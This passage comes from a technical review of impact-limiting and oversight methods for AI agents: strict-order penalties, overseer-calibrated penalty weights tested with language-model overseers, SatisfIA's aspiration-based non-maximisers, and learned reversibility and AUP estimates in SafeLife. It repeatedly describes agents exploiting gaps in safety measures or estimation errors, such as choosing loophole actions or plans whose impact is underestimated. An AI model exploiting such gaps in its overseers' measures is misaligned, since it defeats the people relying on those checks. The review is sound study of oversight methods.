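$$\alpha_4\, c > 2B\,\alpha_5,$$

because even the largest possible gain in task reward can't make up for the smallest impact. A strict order is therefore a penalty with a very high weight, and it needs a bounded task reward for the same reason that Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty does.

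A strict order would stop the box robot from making any deliveries. Rewards range from 0 to 10 and the smallest impact is 0.5, so the weight has to be above 20, which is above the top of the window. A strict order is useful only if some plan does the task with as little measured impact as doing nothing. The designer could count only impact above 0.5, but that amounts to a hard constraint, and the designer would again have to decide where to set the limit.

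Nayebi proves that in a single step, the chance that the agent acts without approval, shuts itself off, lies or has any measured impact is at most

$$C\,(\varepsilon_{\text{plan}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}).$$

The first error is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one. The second is the largest error in the learned total score. $C$ shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow.

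The large weights also multiply any errors in the scores. For example, with $B = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, weights of 90, 60, 50, 40 and 1 satisfy the conditions and give a $C$ of about 0.54. Even with perfect planning, each score must then be accurate to about 0.00002 to bring the bound down to 1%. Making the four safety weights a hundred times larger relaxes the required accuracy only to about 0.00004. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the bound gives little information at realistic levels of accuracy.

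A second theorem extends the result to many steps, but few useful agents could meet its condition. Each safety margin has to exceed $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the four safety weights plus $B\alpha_5$. The margin for low impact is always less than $\alpha_4$, and the required gaps make $B_{\max}$ more than $4.5\,\alpha_4$. It follows that $1 > 9\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the discount factor $\gamma$ has to be below 0.1. Such an agent values a reward two steps away at less than 1% of its immediate value, while the robot's long route takes four moves. Nayebi suggests larger gaps for discount factors close to 1, but larger gaps raise both sides of the condition.

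The design also requires every sub-agent to inherit the same five scores. This addresses the problem that an AUP agent could build a helper without a penalty. However, each sub-agent would still have its own impact score, and the sub-agents' effects could add up.

### Letting observed violations set the weight

Overman and Bayati avoid choosing a weight in advance. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, a main agent gives each available action $a$ a utility $U(s,a)$, and several overseers give it scores $q_i(s,a)$. The overseers can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number. The penalty has the same form as AUP's, with $a_0$ as a cautious default action:

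$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The agent takes the action with the highest $U(s,a) - \lambda_t\,\Delta(s,a)$. Someone then reports a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1, where 1 is a full violation, and the weight changes:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

The designer chooses $\alpha$, the acceptable average loss. With $\alpha = 0.05$, a violation raises the weight by $0.95\eta$ and a clean step lowers it by $0.05\eta$, so nineteen clean steps cancel one violation. The rule resembles the Lagrange update, except that it responds to reported violations instead of measured change. The overseers' scores determine which actions become less attractive, by an amount that depends on the losses.

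The guarantee takes three steps to derive.

1. Adding up all the updates shows that the average loss over the first $t+1$ steps is $\alpha + (\lambda_{t+1}-\lambda_0)/(\eta(t+1))$.
2. Above some weight $\bar\lambda$, the agent always takes the default action. That action is assumed to cause no loss, so the weight falls again and never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$.
3. The average loss is therefore at most

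$$\alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{t+1}.$$

This holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent meets. But the overseers must score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, because no weight can discourage an action with a penalty of zero. The reports also have to be accurate. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in the reported losses average out and that a bounded delay matters less and less over time, but a constant bias can raise the loss rate permanently.

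The box robot example shows how long the early phase can last. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and a starting weight of 0, each broken vase raises the weight by 0.095, so the robot breaks 43 vases before the weight passes 4. After that it breaks a vase on about one delivery in twenty, because each clean delivery lowers the weight until the robot breaks another. If the weight starts at 16 instead, the robot makes about 2,400 careful deliveries before it breaks the first vase. A high starting weight is safer here, but the designer needs some idea of how high is enough.

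Overman and Bayati compared this method with AUP at a fixed weight in a grid where an agent walked to a goal through cells inhabited by eight species. The species were plentiful in summer and sparse in winter, and entering an occupied cell counted as a violation. The violation rates were nearly the same (22.9% and 22.5%), but the adaptive agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. The adaptive agent's violation rate also varied much less between runs. In one winter trial of 70 steps, the adaptive agent visited 36 cells and caused a total harm of 55, while the fixed agent visited 19 cells and caused a total harm of 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off because each cell holds fewer animals in winter.

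They also tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which unethical behavior often helps players get ahead. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions for their value in the game. Five overseers, all run on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet counted violations in thirteen categories, such as stealing and betrayal. The default was the action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted any violations beyond that minimum. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps, with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1. The table gives averages for two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*.

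| Agent | Violations, *Hero* | Reward, *Hero* | Violations, *Pendragon* | Reward, *Pendragon* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed within about three percentage points of their targets. Overman and Bayati suggest that the rate in *Hero* exceeded the 5% target because 100 steps were too few for the early phase to fade. Compared with the agent with no penalty, the agent with a 15% target earned about the same in *Hero* and about a fifth less in *Pendragon*.

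The experiment is better evidence that the controller can hit a target than that it prevents unethical behaviour. Sonnet's labels determined the default action, the loss and the reported violations, so any violation it didn't label would not appear in the results. The system also had those labels for every action before it chose one, and could have avoided all the labelled excess violations by always taking the default. In most real tasks, nobody knows which actions are violations until afterwards, if at all.

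The guarantee covers only the average rate of violations, not their severity. At a target of 5%, an agent can commit about 50 violations in 1,000 steps, and the weight rises only after someone has observed one. If an agent deletes a company's only backup, the weight rises by $0.95\eta$, then returns to its previous value after nineteen steps without a violation. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say that it should complement monitoring of individual actions.

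## Using safety criteria to choose among plans that are good enough

Penalties, limits and budgets all leave the agent maximising something, so it has a reason to find any gap in the measure. Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads SatisfIA, a project that avoids maximisation. It states each task as an aspiration, meaning a range of acceptable results. Many plans usually produce a result in that range, and safety criteria help the agent choose among them. For example, a system that managed the climate would have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, and would gain nothing by doing better than that.

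Suppose the owner of the box robot asks for an average score between 6 and 8. Always taking the long route scores 8. Taking the short route four times in five and otherwise standing still also averages 8, but it breaks the vase 80% of the time. Both plans meet the aspiration, so a safety criterion is needed to choose between them.

This differs from satisficing, where the agent aims for at least a certain amount. *aspiration based q learning* repeats Armstrong's warning that a self-improving satisficer could easily reach its goal by turning itself into a maximiser. Giving the range an upper end prevents this, but the agent could still build a helper that maximises, a problem the project leaves for later.

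### From a range to the next action

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the project's series of posts, starts with a single target for the average of one quantity. The agent needs a world model with finitely many states, none of which can recur.

In the project's example, a household robot's goal is to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that has a 2/3 chance of arriving before the market closes. At the market, it buys either three apples or six.

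1. The robot works backwards through the model to find the lowest and highest average it could get after each action. This feasible interval is just 0 for staying at home, 3 to 6 for walking and 2 to 4 for the bus.
2. It gives each action a target as close to 2.5 as that action's interval allows, which means 0 for staying, 3 for walking and 2.5 for the bus.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than 2.5 and one whose target is no lower, such as staying and walking.
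4. It chooses between them at random. If $E$ is the current target and $E_-$ and $E_+$ are the targets of the two actions, it takes the higher one with probability

$$p = \frac{E - E_-}{E_+ - E_-},$$

which is 2.5/3, or 5/6, for walking.

5. After acting, it passes the target on. The new target has the same relative position in the new state's interval as the old one had in the action's interval.

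The last step matters when outcomes depend on chance. If the robot takes the bus, its target of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. Once it reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, so it buys six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise. It reaches the market two times in three, so it still averages 2.5.

Simply reducing the agent's target by what it has already received would not work. In an example from *aspiration based q learning*, an agent with a target of 10 is equally likely to get 15 at once or to get 1 and then be able to collect 9 more. After getting 15 it would need −5, which it can't get, and after getting 1 it would collect the other 9, so it averages 12.5. To average 10, it would have to collect fewer than 9 more after getting 1, even though that start gave it no surplus.

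A target range works in much the same way. If the robot wants 2 to 3 apples on average, each action gets the closest range that fits within its interval and is no wider than the original. The midpoints of the ranges determine the probability of each action. Walking gets a range of 3 to 4 and staying gets 0, so the robot walks five times in seven and averages between 2.1 and 2.9 apples. A range leaves more policies to choose from than an exact target does. If each randomised policy is a point in space, the policies that land in a range fill a solid region, rather than the thin surface that an exact average typically gives.

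### What the guarantee covers

Call the total change in the quantity $\tau$ and the starting range $\mathcal{E}_0$. If the world model predicts the transition probabilities correctly and $\mathcal{E}_0$ lies within the feasible interval of the starting state, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \in \mathcal{E}_0.$$

The proof works backwards from the end of the episode. Mixing the two actions keeps the average within the range. Passing the range on to the next state also keeps the average within it, because an action's feasible interval is the average of the intervals of the states it can lead to, plus whatever the quantity gains on the way. Neither step depends on how the agent chooses the two actions, so safety criteria can influence the choice without affecting the guarantee.

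The guarantee fails if the model is wrong. If the bus really arrives only one time in three, a robot that takes it averages 1.25 apples, half its target.

Even with a perfect model, the guarantee covers only an average. An agent could satisfy it by choosing at random, with the right probabilities, whether to maximise or minimise for the whole episode. The project warns that a system asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The stepwise algorithm usually finds something more moderate. But if the target lies outside an action's interval, the algorithm sets that action's target to one end of the interval, and an agent that takes the action behaves like a maximiser or a minimiser from then on. The project suggests making this behaviour less extreme by computing the intervals from two more moderate policies.

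Requiring only an average score also brings back a problem with penalties. When delivering the box added 0.9 to the measured change and breaking the vase added 0.1, no penalty weight made the robot take the long route. Suppose the robot has to average at least 6 points with as little measured change as possible. It can take the short route 60% of the time, which adds 0.6 on average, or the long route 75% of the time, which adds 0.675, so it still chooses the short route and breaks the vase.

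Designers can extend the guarantee to harms they can specify. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* allows several quantities at once, with a convex set of acceptable averages. For example, a designer could ask an agent to buy ten apples or oranges, in any mix, for at most one euro each. The quantities can also be probabilities of events, so a designer could require the agent to make a delivery with at least 95% probability and limit the probability of breaking a vase to 1%. For $d$ quantities, the algorithm replaces the interval used for a single quantity with a shape that has $d+1$ corners, such as a triangle for two, and each corner is the result of a reference policy. The agent freely draws one of the available actions and mixes in others only as much as it must to meet its target.

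The safety criteria influence only the harms that no one named, and they rank below the task. If the box robot's owner asks for an average between 9 and 10, the robot has to take the short route at least half the time, however badly that route scores on the criteria. Nayebi's strict order puts safety first, which risks an agent that does nothing. When the task comes first, the agent does it whenever it is feasible, so the owner has to choose a range that some harmless plan can meet.

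### Fourteen apples in a week

To show how a safety criterion can go wrong, the project gives an agent a week to bring home fourteen apples. Each day it can harvest or eat up to six. Harvesting two apples a day would meet the target without any extreme action. The project tried to steer the agent towards moderate plans like this with simple criteria.

One criterion penalises extreme aspirations. If $\underline{Q}(a)$ and $\overline{Q}(a)$ are the ends of the feasible interval for action $a$ and $E(a)$ is its target, the loss is

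$$4\left(\frac{E(a) - \underline{Q}(a)}{\overline{Q}(a) - \underline{Q}(a)} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is 0 in the middle of the interval and 1 at either end. After harvesting $a$ apples on the first day, the agent can finish with anything from $a - 36$ to $a + 36$. The middle of that interval is $a$, so the target of 14 is closest to the middle when $a$ is 6. The agent therefore harvests 6, 6 and 2 apples and then rests.

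The other criterion applies the same formula to the daily amount, which can be anything from −6 to 6. Doing nothing now has the lowest loss, so the agent idles for as long as it can still harvest fourteen apples in total. After four idle days, it harvests 2, 6 and 6 apples over the next three days.

Adding the two losses doesn't produce an even plan either. The agent starts slowly, because the scaling in the two definitions makes the daily amount count 36 times as much on the first day as it does in the project's calculation. That calculation leaves out the scaling and adds squared differences in apples, which gives harvests of 6, 4, 2 and 1, with the last apple picked on one of the remaining days. The table's last column is the sum of the squared daily amounts.

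| What the agent minimises each day | Apples on days 1 to 7 | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme aspirations | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Extreme daily amounts | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 | 76 |
| Both, without scaling | 6, 4, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 58 |
| Both, as defined | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 | 48 |
| (Even plan, for comparison) | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 28 |

With the correctly scaled sum, the agent never takes six apples in one day, so the sum works better than the project reports. But the agent still leaves nine of the fourteen apples until the last two days.

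These criteria fail because they cover only the next step. An idle first day lowers that day's loss, but the formula leaves out the heavy days it causes later. An agent that minimised the sum of squares over the whole week would harvest two apples a day. The project therefore turned to measures that can be calculated recursively over the whole future, such as disordering potential and terminal state distance. Even so, terminal state distance can't distinguish these plans if the state records only the stock of apples, because they all end with fourteen.

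### Combining several criteria

A designer with several criteria can multiply each loss by a weight and add up the results. The losses must be on a common scale, and a good result on one criterion can make up for a bad result on another, however bad. If plan A has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 and plan B has losses of 0.55 on both criteria, weights of 0.5 give A a total of 0.5 and B a total of 0.55. A is chosen even though its loss on one criterion is close to the worst possible.

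The project suggests limiting such trade-offs with a formula from economics that has constant elasticity of substitution. For losses $L_i$ between 0 and 1 and weights $b_i$ that add up to 1, the combined loss is

$$L = 1 - \left(\sum_i b_i (1 - L_i)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho = 1$, this is the weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, the worst criterion counts for more, and in the limit $\rho \to -\infty$ only the worst criterion counts.

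| Plan | ρ = 1 | ρ = −1 | ρ → −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.1 and 0.9) | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| B (0.55 and 0.55) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The designer still has to choose $\rho$ and put the losses on comparable scales. A criterion that gives high scores to harmless actions is also a bigger problem at low values of $\rho$, because the other criteria cannot offset it.

An agent can apply the criteria as successive filters instead of adding their losses together. It first keeps the actions that do well on one criterion, for example those whose loss is in the lowest tenth of the range between the best and the worst. It then filters the remaining actions by a second criterion, and so on. The order matters because an action that fails the first filter is never considered under the second.

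A relative threshold like this also depends on the worst action available. Suppose four actions have losses of 0, 0.05, 0.08 and 1. The threshold is 0.1, so three pass. If the worst action becomes unavailable, the threshold drops to 0.008 and only the first passes, although the other two are no more dangerous than before. The filter also lets at least one action through even when every action is terrible.

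### Why not take the lowest loss?

However the criteria are combined, the project advises against always taking the action with the lowest loss. Designers will probably have forgotten some aspect of safety, and a system that strictly minimised the combined loss would exploit that gap, just as a maximiser exploits a misspecified reward. For example, a fire that removes all later disorder scores well on disordering potential.

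Instead, the agent makes a softmin choice and draws each candidate action with probability

$$\pi(a) \propto e^{-\beta L(a)}.$$

A larger $\beta$ brings the choice of action closer to strict minimisation, and $\beta = 0$ makes all actions equally likely. The project suggests setting $\beta = \eta / (L_{\max} - L_{\min})$, which makes the action with the lowest loss $e^\eta$ times as likely as the one with the highest. With $\eta = 4.6$, the ratio is about 100.

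Suppose an agent has 1,000 adequate actions, one with a loss of 0 and the rest with a loss of 1. If the zero-loss action is a loophole, meaning a harmful action that the criteria fail to recognise, an agent that strictly minimises the loss will always take it. An agent that uses softmin, with the zero-loss action 100 times as likely as each of the others, will take it only 9% of the time. But if the criteria are right, the zero-loss action is the only safe one, and the softmin agent will take a harmful action 91% of the time. Filtering out the actions with a loss of 1 would prevent this, but would leave only the loophole if the criteria are wrong. How random the agent should be therefore depends on how far the designer trusts the loss, which can't be determined from the loss itself.

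*Non-maximizing policies* also argues that choosing at random is itself a safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. This is plausible when causing harm requires precision. For example, random characters typed into a database terminal are unlikely to form a harmful command. But the argument is wrong for a car on a winding road, where most steering angles lead off the road. A softmin choice over all available actions also lacks a quantilizer's bound on expected harm. The designer can add a penalty to the loss for departing from a default policy, but that sets only a soft limit.

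The number of actions also depends on how the designer describes them. Splitting one harmful action into ten variants makes that action up to ten times as likely. Small risks at each step also add up over an episode.

The final probabilities can also differ from the softmin probabilities, because the agent mixes its candidates to stay on target. If only one action can correct an overshoot, the agent may have to take it even if its loss is high. Randomness seems most useful here as a hedge between plans that already look safe on several criteria, and much less useful as a substitute for those criteria.

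### Beyond small planning problems

The project began with learning instead of planning. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a bachelor's internship under Heitzig that adapted Q-learning and its neural-network version, DQN, to aim for a target.

The simplest variant has a setting that ranges from 0 (always minimise) to 1 (always maximise). A setting of 0.5 doesn't reliably give half the result. In one small example, the average result was 20 times the square of the setting, so 0.5 gave 5 out of a possible 20. The intern therefore tried passing a target from step to step, as the planning algorithm does. The results were promising in repeated choices between slot machines but fell short in more complex environments, including a boat-racing grid and an empty room.

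*aspiration based q learning* traces much of the trouble to inaccurate value estimates. An ordinary Q-learning agent only has to rank the best action first, but an agent that rescales its target needs accurate estimates of how much each action is worth. Early in training, its estimates were too low. In the slot-machine task, agents began their episodes by taking the most rewarding actions, whatever their target, even though they were designed not to maximise reward. Later in training, they learned to compensate by avoiding reward towards the end of the episode, which brought the average down. When the intern trained the upper and lower limits separately for a million steps, rescaling caught up with plain subtraction in the slot-machine and boat tasks, but the agent still did poorly in the empty room.

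After these difficulties the project switched to planning with a known model. *Non-maximizing policies* includes an illustrative ten-step run on a 5-by-5 grid with random changes in two quantities. It also reports 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, in randomly generated decision trees with about a million end states. On average, the algorithm needed fewer than $2d+1$ attempts to find suitable reference policies for $d$ quantities. This is encouraging for the amount of computation required, but neither these tests nor the learning experiments measured side effects.

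SatisfIA's website lists tests in safety gridworlds as part of the programme and describes the team as about 15 part-time volunteers looking for funding. The series of posts was meant to include one presenting a set of test environments for the criteria and one looking more closely at the farsighted criteria. Neither had appeared by January 2026, when the series had five posts, the latest from July 2024.

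Heitzig's later work on human power, both with Potham and in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, keeps the randomness but drops the range of results that count as good enough. Heitzig and Potham report that such an agent might also shift power between people or from one period to another. They call for tests in large, safety-critical environments with real people and agents that use neural networks.

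*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds while a language model is generating a response. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one main reward and requires secondary objectives to reach an acceptable level. If harmlessness is a secondary objective, the model has to be safe enough and then as helpful as possible, whereas a SatisfIA agent has to do the task well enough and then favours safer plans. SITAlign is therefore closer to a hard constraint on a maximiser, and the model can still score higher by exploiting errors in the main reward.

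## Estimating the measures with learned models

Most of the experiments so far used grids small enough for an agent to keep a table of every state. A warehouse viewed through a camera has far too many states for that, so the agent has to estimate each measure from limited experience, usually with neural networks. A network produces an estimate even for a state that was not in its training data, but the estimate may be wrong.

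### What has to be estimated

An inaction baseline requires a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing. AUP requires the value of each auxiliary goal after each action, and relative reachability requires the chance of getting from any state to any other. The table below counts one entry per pair of states for reachability and, for AUP, one row of action values per state for each of thirty goals, the default number in Turner and colleagues' small grids.

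| World | States | Pairs of states | AUP rows, thirty goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 lamps, each on or off | 1,024 | 1 million | 30,720 |
| 20 lamps | 1 million | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 26-by-26 grid, each cell alive or dead | $3 \times 10^{203}$ | $10^{407}$ | $9 \times 10^{204}$ |

AUP's tables grow much more slowly than reachability's, but no computer could store either for the last world. A neural network replaces the table with a fixed number of adjustable weights, so training takes most of the resources. In the largest AUP experiment, described below, each auxiliary goal took a million steps of practice. Thirty goals would have taken 30 million steps, six times as many as the agent's whole training run.

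Forecasting inaction takes extra computation. For an episode of 1,000 steps, inaction since the start takes one extra simulation of 1,000 steps. Stepwise inaction with rollouts of 100 steps takes two rollouts at every step, or 200,000 simulated steps in total. Outside a simulator, the agent also has to learn the model it uses for these forecasts. AUP can avoid both the simulation and the learned model by reading the values of the action and the no-op from the same network, in the current state. But this version, which uses no rollouts, failed the off-switch test in the small grids.

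### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a much harder test than the small grids. Its levels follow Conway's Game of Life, in which a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The agent moves around the grid and can create or destroy life in adjacent cells. It earns 3 points for each new cell in a blue target area, 1 for each red cell it removes and 1 for reaching the exit. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are often fragile, and a careless move can start changes that spread. Some levels contain spawners, which create yellow cells at random.

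To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run the level for another 1,000 steps after the episode ends and record how often each square holds a green cell. They do the same for a copy of the level in which the agent never acted. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two records, which is the smallest total penalty for turning one into the other. The penalty for moving a cell by $m$ squares is $\tanh(m/5)$, or 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. The penalty for adding or removing a cell is 1, so destroying an isolated block of four cells adds 4 to the score.

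*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) trains a separate safety agent on SafeLife's side-effect signal. It explains that the extra steps give the patterns time to settle. Averaging over these steps is also close to Armstrong and Levinstein's idea of comparing probabilities instead of single histories. But Wainwright and Eckersley use the comparison only to test agents. Training on it would amount to telling the agent to leave green cells alone, which would be another list of prohibitions.

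They trained their own agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, and penalised some of them for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels without spawners, a penalty weight of 1 lowered damage to green patterns from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum when the task was to create patterns, and from 0.27 to 0.19 when it was to remove them. Task performance fell slightly. In levels with spawners, the penalty caused interference. In the removal task, a weight of 0.5 raised disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent destroyed new cells to keep the level as it was. In a navigation task, a weight of only 0.1 cut the share of completed levels from 64% to 6.7% and did not reduce the damage.

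### AUP with a single learned goal

In *Avoiding side effects in complex environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP on SafeLife. The random goals in the small grids had assigned a separate reward to every state. Learning such goals in SafeLife would have taken far too much experience, so they generated one goal from the screen instead.

1. The agent acts at random for 100,000 steps and records what it sees.
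2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it, learns to reduce each screen to a single number.
3. That number becomes the reward for the auxiliary goal, and another network spends a million steps learning the goal's Q-values.
4. The researchers freeze this network and train a new agent for 3.9 million steps on the task reward minus the AUP penalty. They raise the weight gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that meets a high penalty too early stops acting.

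Nobody chose what the number should represent. Two of the comparison agents used the standard algorithms PPO and DQN without a penalty. A third used PPO with a penalty for cells that differed from their starting state. The fourth was a version of AUP whose goal was a random weighting of a shrunken screen image. Each agent trained on a set of eight levels and was evaluated on the same levels. The table compares two of the agents with PPO.

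| Task | AUP, reward | AUP, side effects | Starting-state penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, fewer green cells | Higher than PPO | 28% of PPO's | Few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns, more green cells | Lower than PPO | 63% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
| Create patterns, with spawners | 111% of PPO's | 39% | Usually no reward |
| Remove red cells | About the same as PPO | About 75% | Fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |

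AUP had its smallest effect in the removal task, where it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. Its reward was worst in the levels with more green cells, where it earned less than both PPO and DQN and took about 780 steps per episode, compared with 472 for PPO. In both tasks the simple starting-state penalty prevented more damage than AUP, because nothing in those levels changes unless the agent disturbs it. AUP's advantage was clearest in the levels with spawners. The paper contradicts itself about the version with the random weighting in those levels, reporting both that it did extremely poorly and that it matched AUP's reward with 48% fewer side effects than PPO.

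The researchers then varied AUP's settings on the easiest pattern-creation task. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* gives these averages:

| Agent | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| AUP, one goal, final weight 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| AUP, two goals | 29.6 | 2.42 |
| AUP, four goals | 9.6 | 3.77 |
| AUP, eight goals | 0.2 | 1.27 |
| AUP, one goal, final weight 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |

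With the default settings, AUP had 52% of PPO's side effects here but 28% in the main experiment on the same kind of task, so the results depend a lot on which levels the agent gets. Giving the agent a new level every episode is a fairer test of general caution. In that test, AUP matched PPO's reward if the autoencoder kept sixteen numbers instead of one, but it reduced side effects by only 22%.

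More goals should protect more abilities, and in the small grids adding goals did reduce side effects. Here, though, the agent earned almost no reward with eight goals. The researchers suggest that one goal is enough because destroying a pattern makes most goals harder to achieve, but that doesn't explain why four or eight were worse. They also suspect the penalty helped the agent learn its task, since AUP learned faster than PPO once the penalty began. If so, part of AUP's success had little to do with preserving abilities.

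These results are six years old, and there seems to be little deep-learning work on general side-effect penalties from 2024 to 2026. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) has an agent estimate values in imagined situations and penalises actions that lower those values relative to stepwise inaction. Overman and Bayati list the need to calculate auxiliary Q-functions among AUP's limitations, so they use overseers' scores instead. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) measures reversibility, but for reset-free reinforcement learning, where nobody restores the environment between attempts.

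### Learning what can be undone

Reachability is also hard to learn from images. Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* notes that judging whether an action is reversible takes a working knowledge of physics that agents usually lack. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) takes a shortcut, inferring reversibility from whether the order of two observations can be predicted. People can tell that a photograph of a whole vase came before one of the same vase in pieces, but they can't tell the order of two photographs of a box in different places. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) had already used the direction of time to detect disruptions that are hard to reverse.

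Grinsztajn and colleagues take pairs of observations from the agent's experience, at most a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffle each pair. A network learns to predict which observation came first. Let $\psi(x, y)$ be the probability that $y$ comes after $x$ when both appear in a trajectory. The estimated reversibility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\bar\varphi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\psi(s', s)\right],$$

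where $s'$ is the state that follows. In words, this is the probability that the old state comes after the new one. For breaking a vase it is 0, and for a box that the agent keeps pushing back and forth it is about 1/2.

$\bar\varphi(s,a)$ is provably at least half the probability that the agent, behaving as usual, will return to $s$. An estimate of 0.05 therefore means the agent returns at most 10% of the time. But an agent that doesn't return may still be able to. If it always visits the kitchen before the hall, the network will treat going to the hall as irreversible. To reduce this problem, the method relies on agents whose behaviour changes during training and stays partly random.

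A second result covers what the agent could do, but it is much weaker. If the agent takes every action with probability at least $\rho$, an estimate below $\rho^K/2$ proves that it can't undo the action in $K$ steps. In the researchers' example from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, one push takes at least 17 moves to undo. With $\rho = 0.05$, the estimate would have to be below $4 \times 10^{-23}$ to rule out undoing the push in 17 steps, and no trained network is that precise.

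The method did well in practice without such proofs. Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimate either as a penalty on irreversible changes or as a filter that rejects an action and samples another.

- In Sokoban, the penalty improved a standard agent, which then consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the set.
- In a pole-balancing task with no reward, an agent trained only on the penalty reached the maximum score of 200 steps.
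- In a version of that task with up to 50,000 steps, random actions with the filter kept the pole up seemingly forever. The best scores of two trained agents without it were 1,152 and 2,801. The network had learned from random episodes that lasted about 20 steps.
- In a grid with a lawn and a stone path, an agent with the filter never stepped on the grass during training, though it learned the task more slowly.

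The network behind the lawn result had first learned from a random agent's trajectories, and it could hardly have learned that grass spoils unless that agent had walked on some. To train the network for a real building, the designer would need records of broken vases or a good simulator. Irreversible moves are nearly always bad in these tasks, but a robot cook has to break eggs. If the camera can see a calendar clock, the network can order any two images by time, so every action looks irreversible.

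In *Learning to Undo*, Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) criticise the method for using a fixed time window and a single threshold for all actions. Their agent records how often it returns to the same state within $K$ steps of each action. It also undoes a step that looks much worse than expected by returning to the previous state. In a small grid with a cliff, this reduced falls by more than 99.8%. However, they found that the undo step was the critical component, and few real environments provide one. Counting returns to exactly the same state also works only in small worlds.

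### Where the estimates go wrong

A learned measure misses changes that the agent can't observe. Suppose the box robot pushes a closed cupboard and breaks the glasses inside. The camera image hardly changes, so neither AUP nor learned reversibility registers much impact. As of 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli had not tested AUP in environments where part of the state is hidden. An ensemble (several networks trained separately for the same task) would not help, because all the networks would receive the same image of the closed door and miss the damage. The robot needs another sensor, or at least a memory of what was in the cupboard.

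Effects that arrive late are also easy to miss. The discount factor in the SafeLife experiment was 0.97, so an effect 100 steps away had about 5% of the weight of an immediate one. But the side-effect score covered 1,000 steps after the episode. A designer can extend the horizon, but a learned world model's errors then build up. If a model has an independent 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, it gets all of 100 steps right only 37% of the time. Disagreement within an ensemble can show where a forecast becomes unreliable, but it can't show what happens after the forecast ends.

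Ensembles are more useful when a plan leads somewhere unfamiliar. In SafeLife, researchers froze the auxiliary network before the AUP agent started learning, so the agent could move into situations where the network had little training data. Networks that start from different random weights tend to give similar estimates where they had plenty of data and different estimates elsewhere. The agent can use the highest of their impact estimates, much as the cautious bound on catastrophe uses the worst plausible theory.

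Sorstkins and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for this approach with ActSafe, a method that learns a probabilistic model of its environment, explores optimistically and is pessimistic about safety. They report that it has guarantees for a finite amount of data and scales to high-dimensional tasks. But it enforces safety constraints, which is easier than measuring change in general because someone has already defined what counts as unsafe.

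Planning makes estimation errors worse, because an agent that looks for plans with low estimated impact tends to pick ones whose impact is underestimated. Suppose 100 plans all have a true impact of 10, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The estimates are right on average, but the lowest will be about 5. With 10,000 plans, it will be about 2.3. A more thorough search therefore finds plans with lower estimates, even though their true impact is the same.

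If five networks make independent errors and the agent uses the highest estimate for each plan, the lowest of these estimates among the 100 plans is about 9.3. If all five make the same errors, it is still about 5. For networks trained on the same data, it is probably in between.

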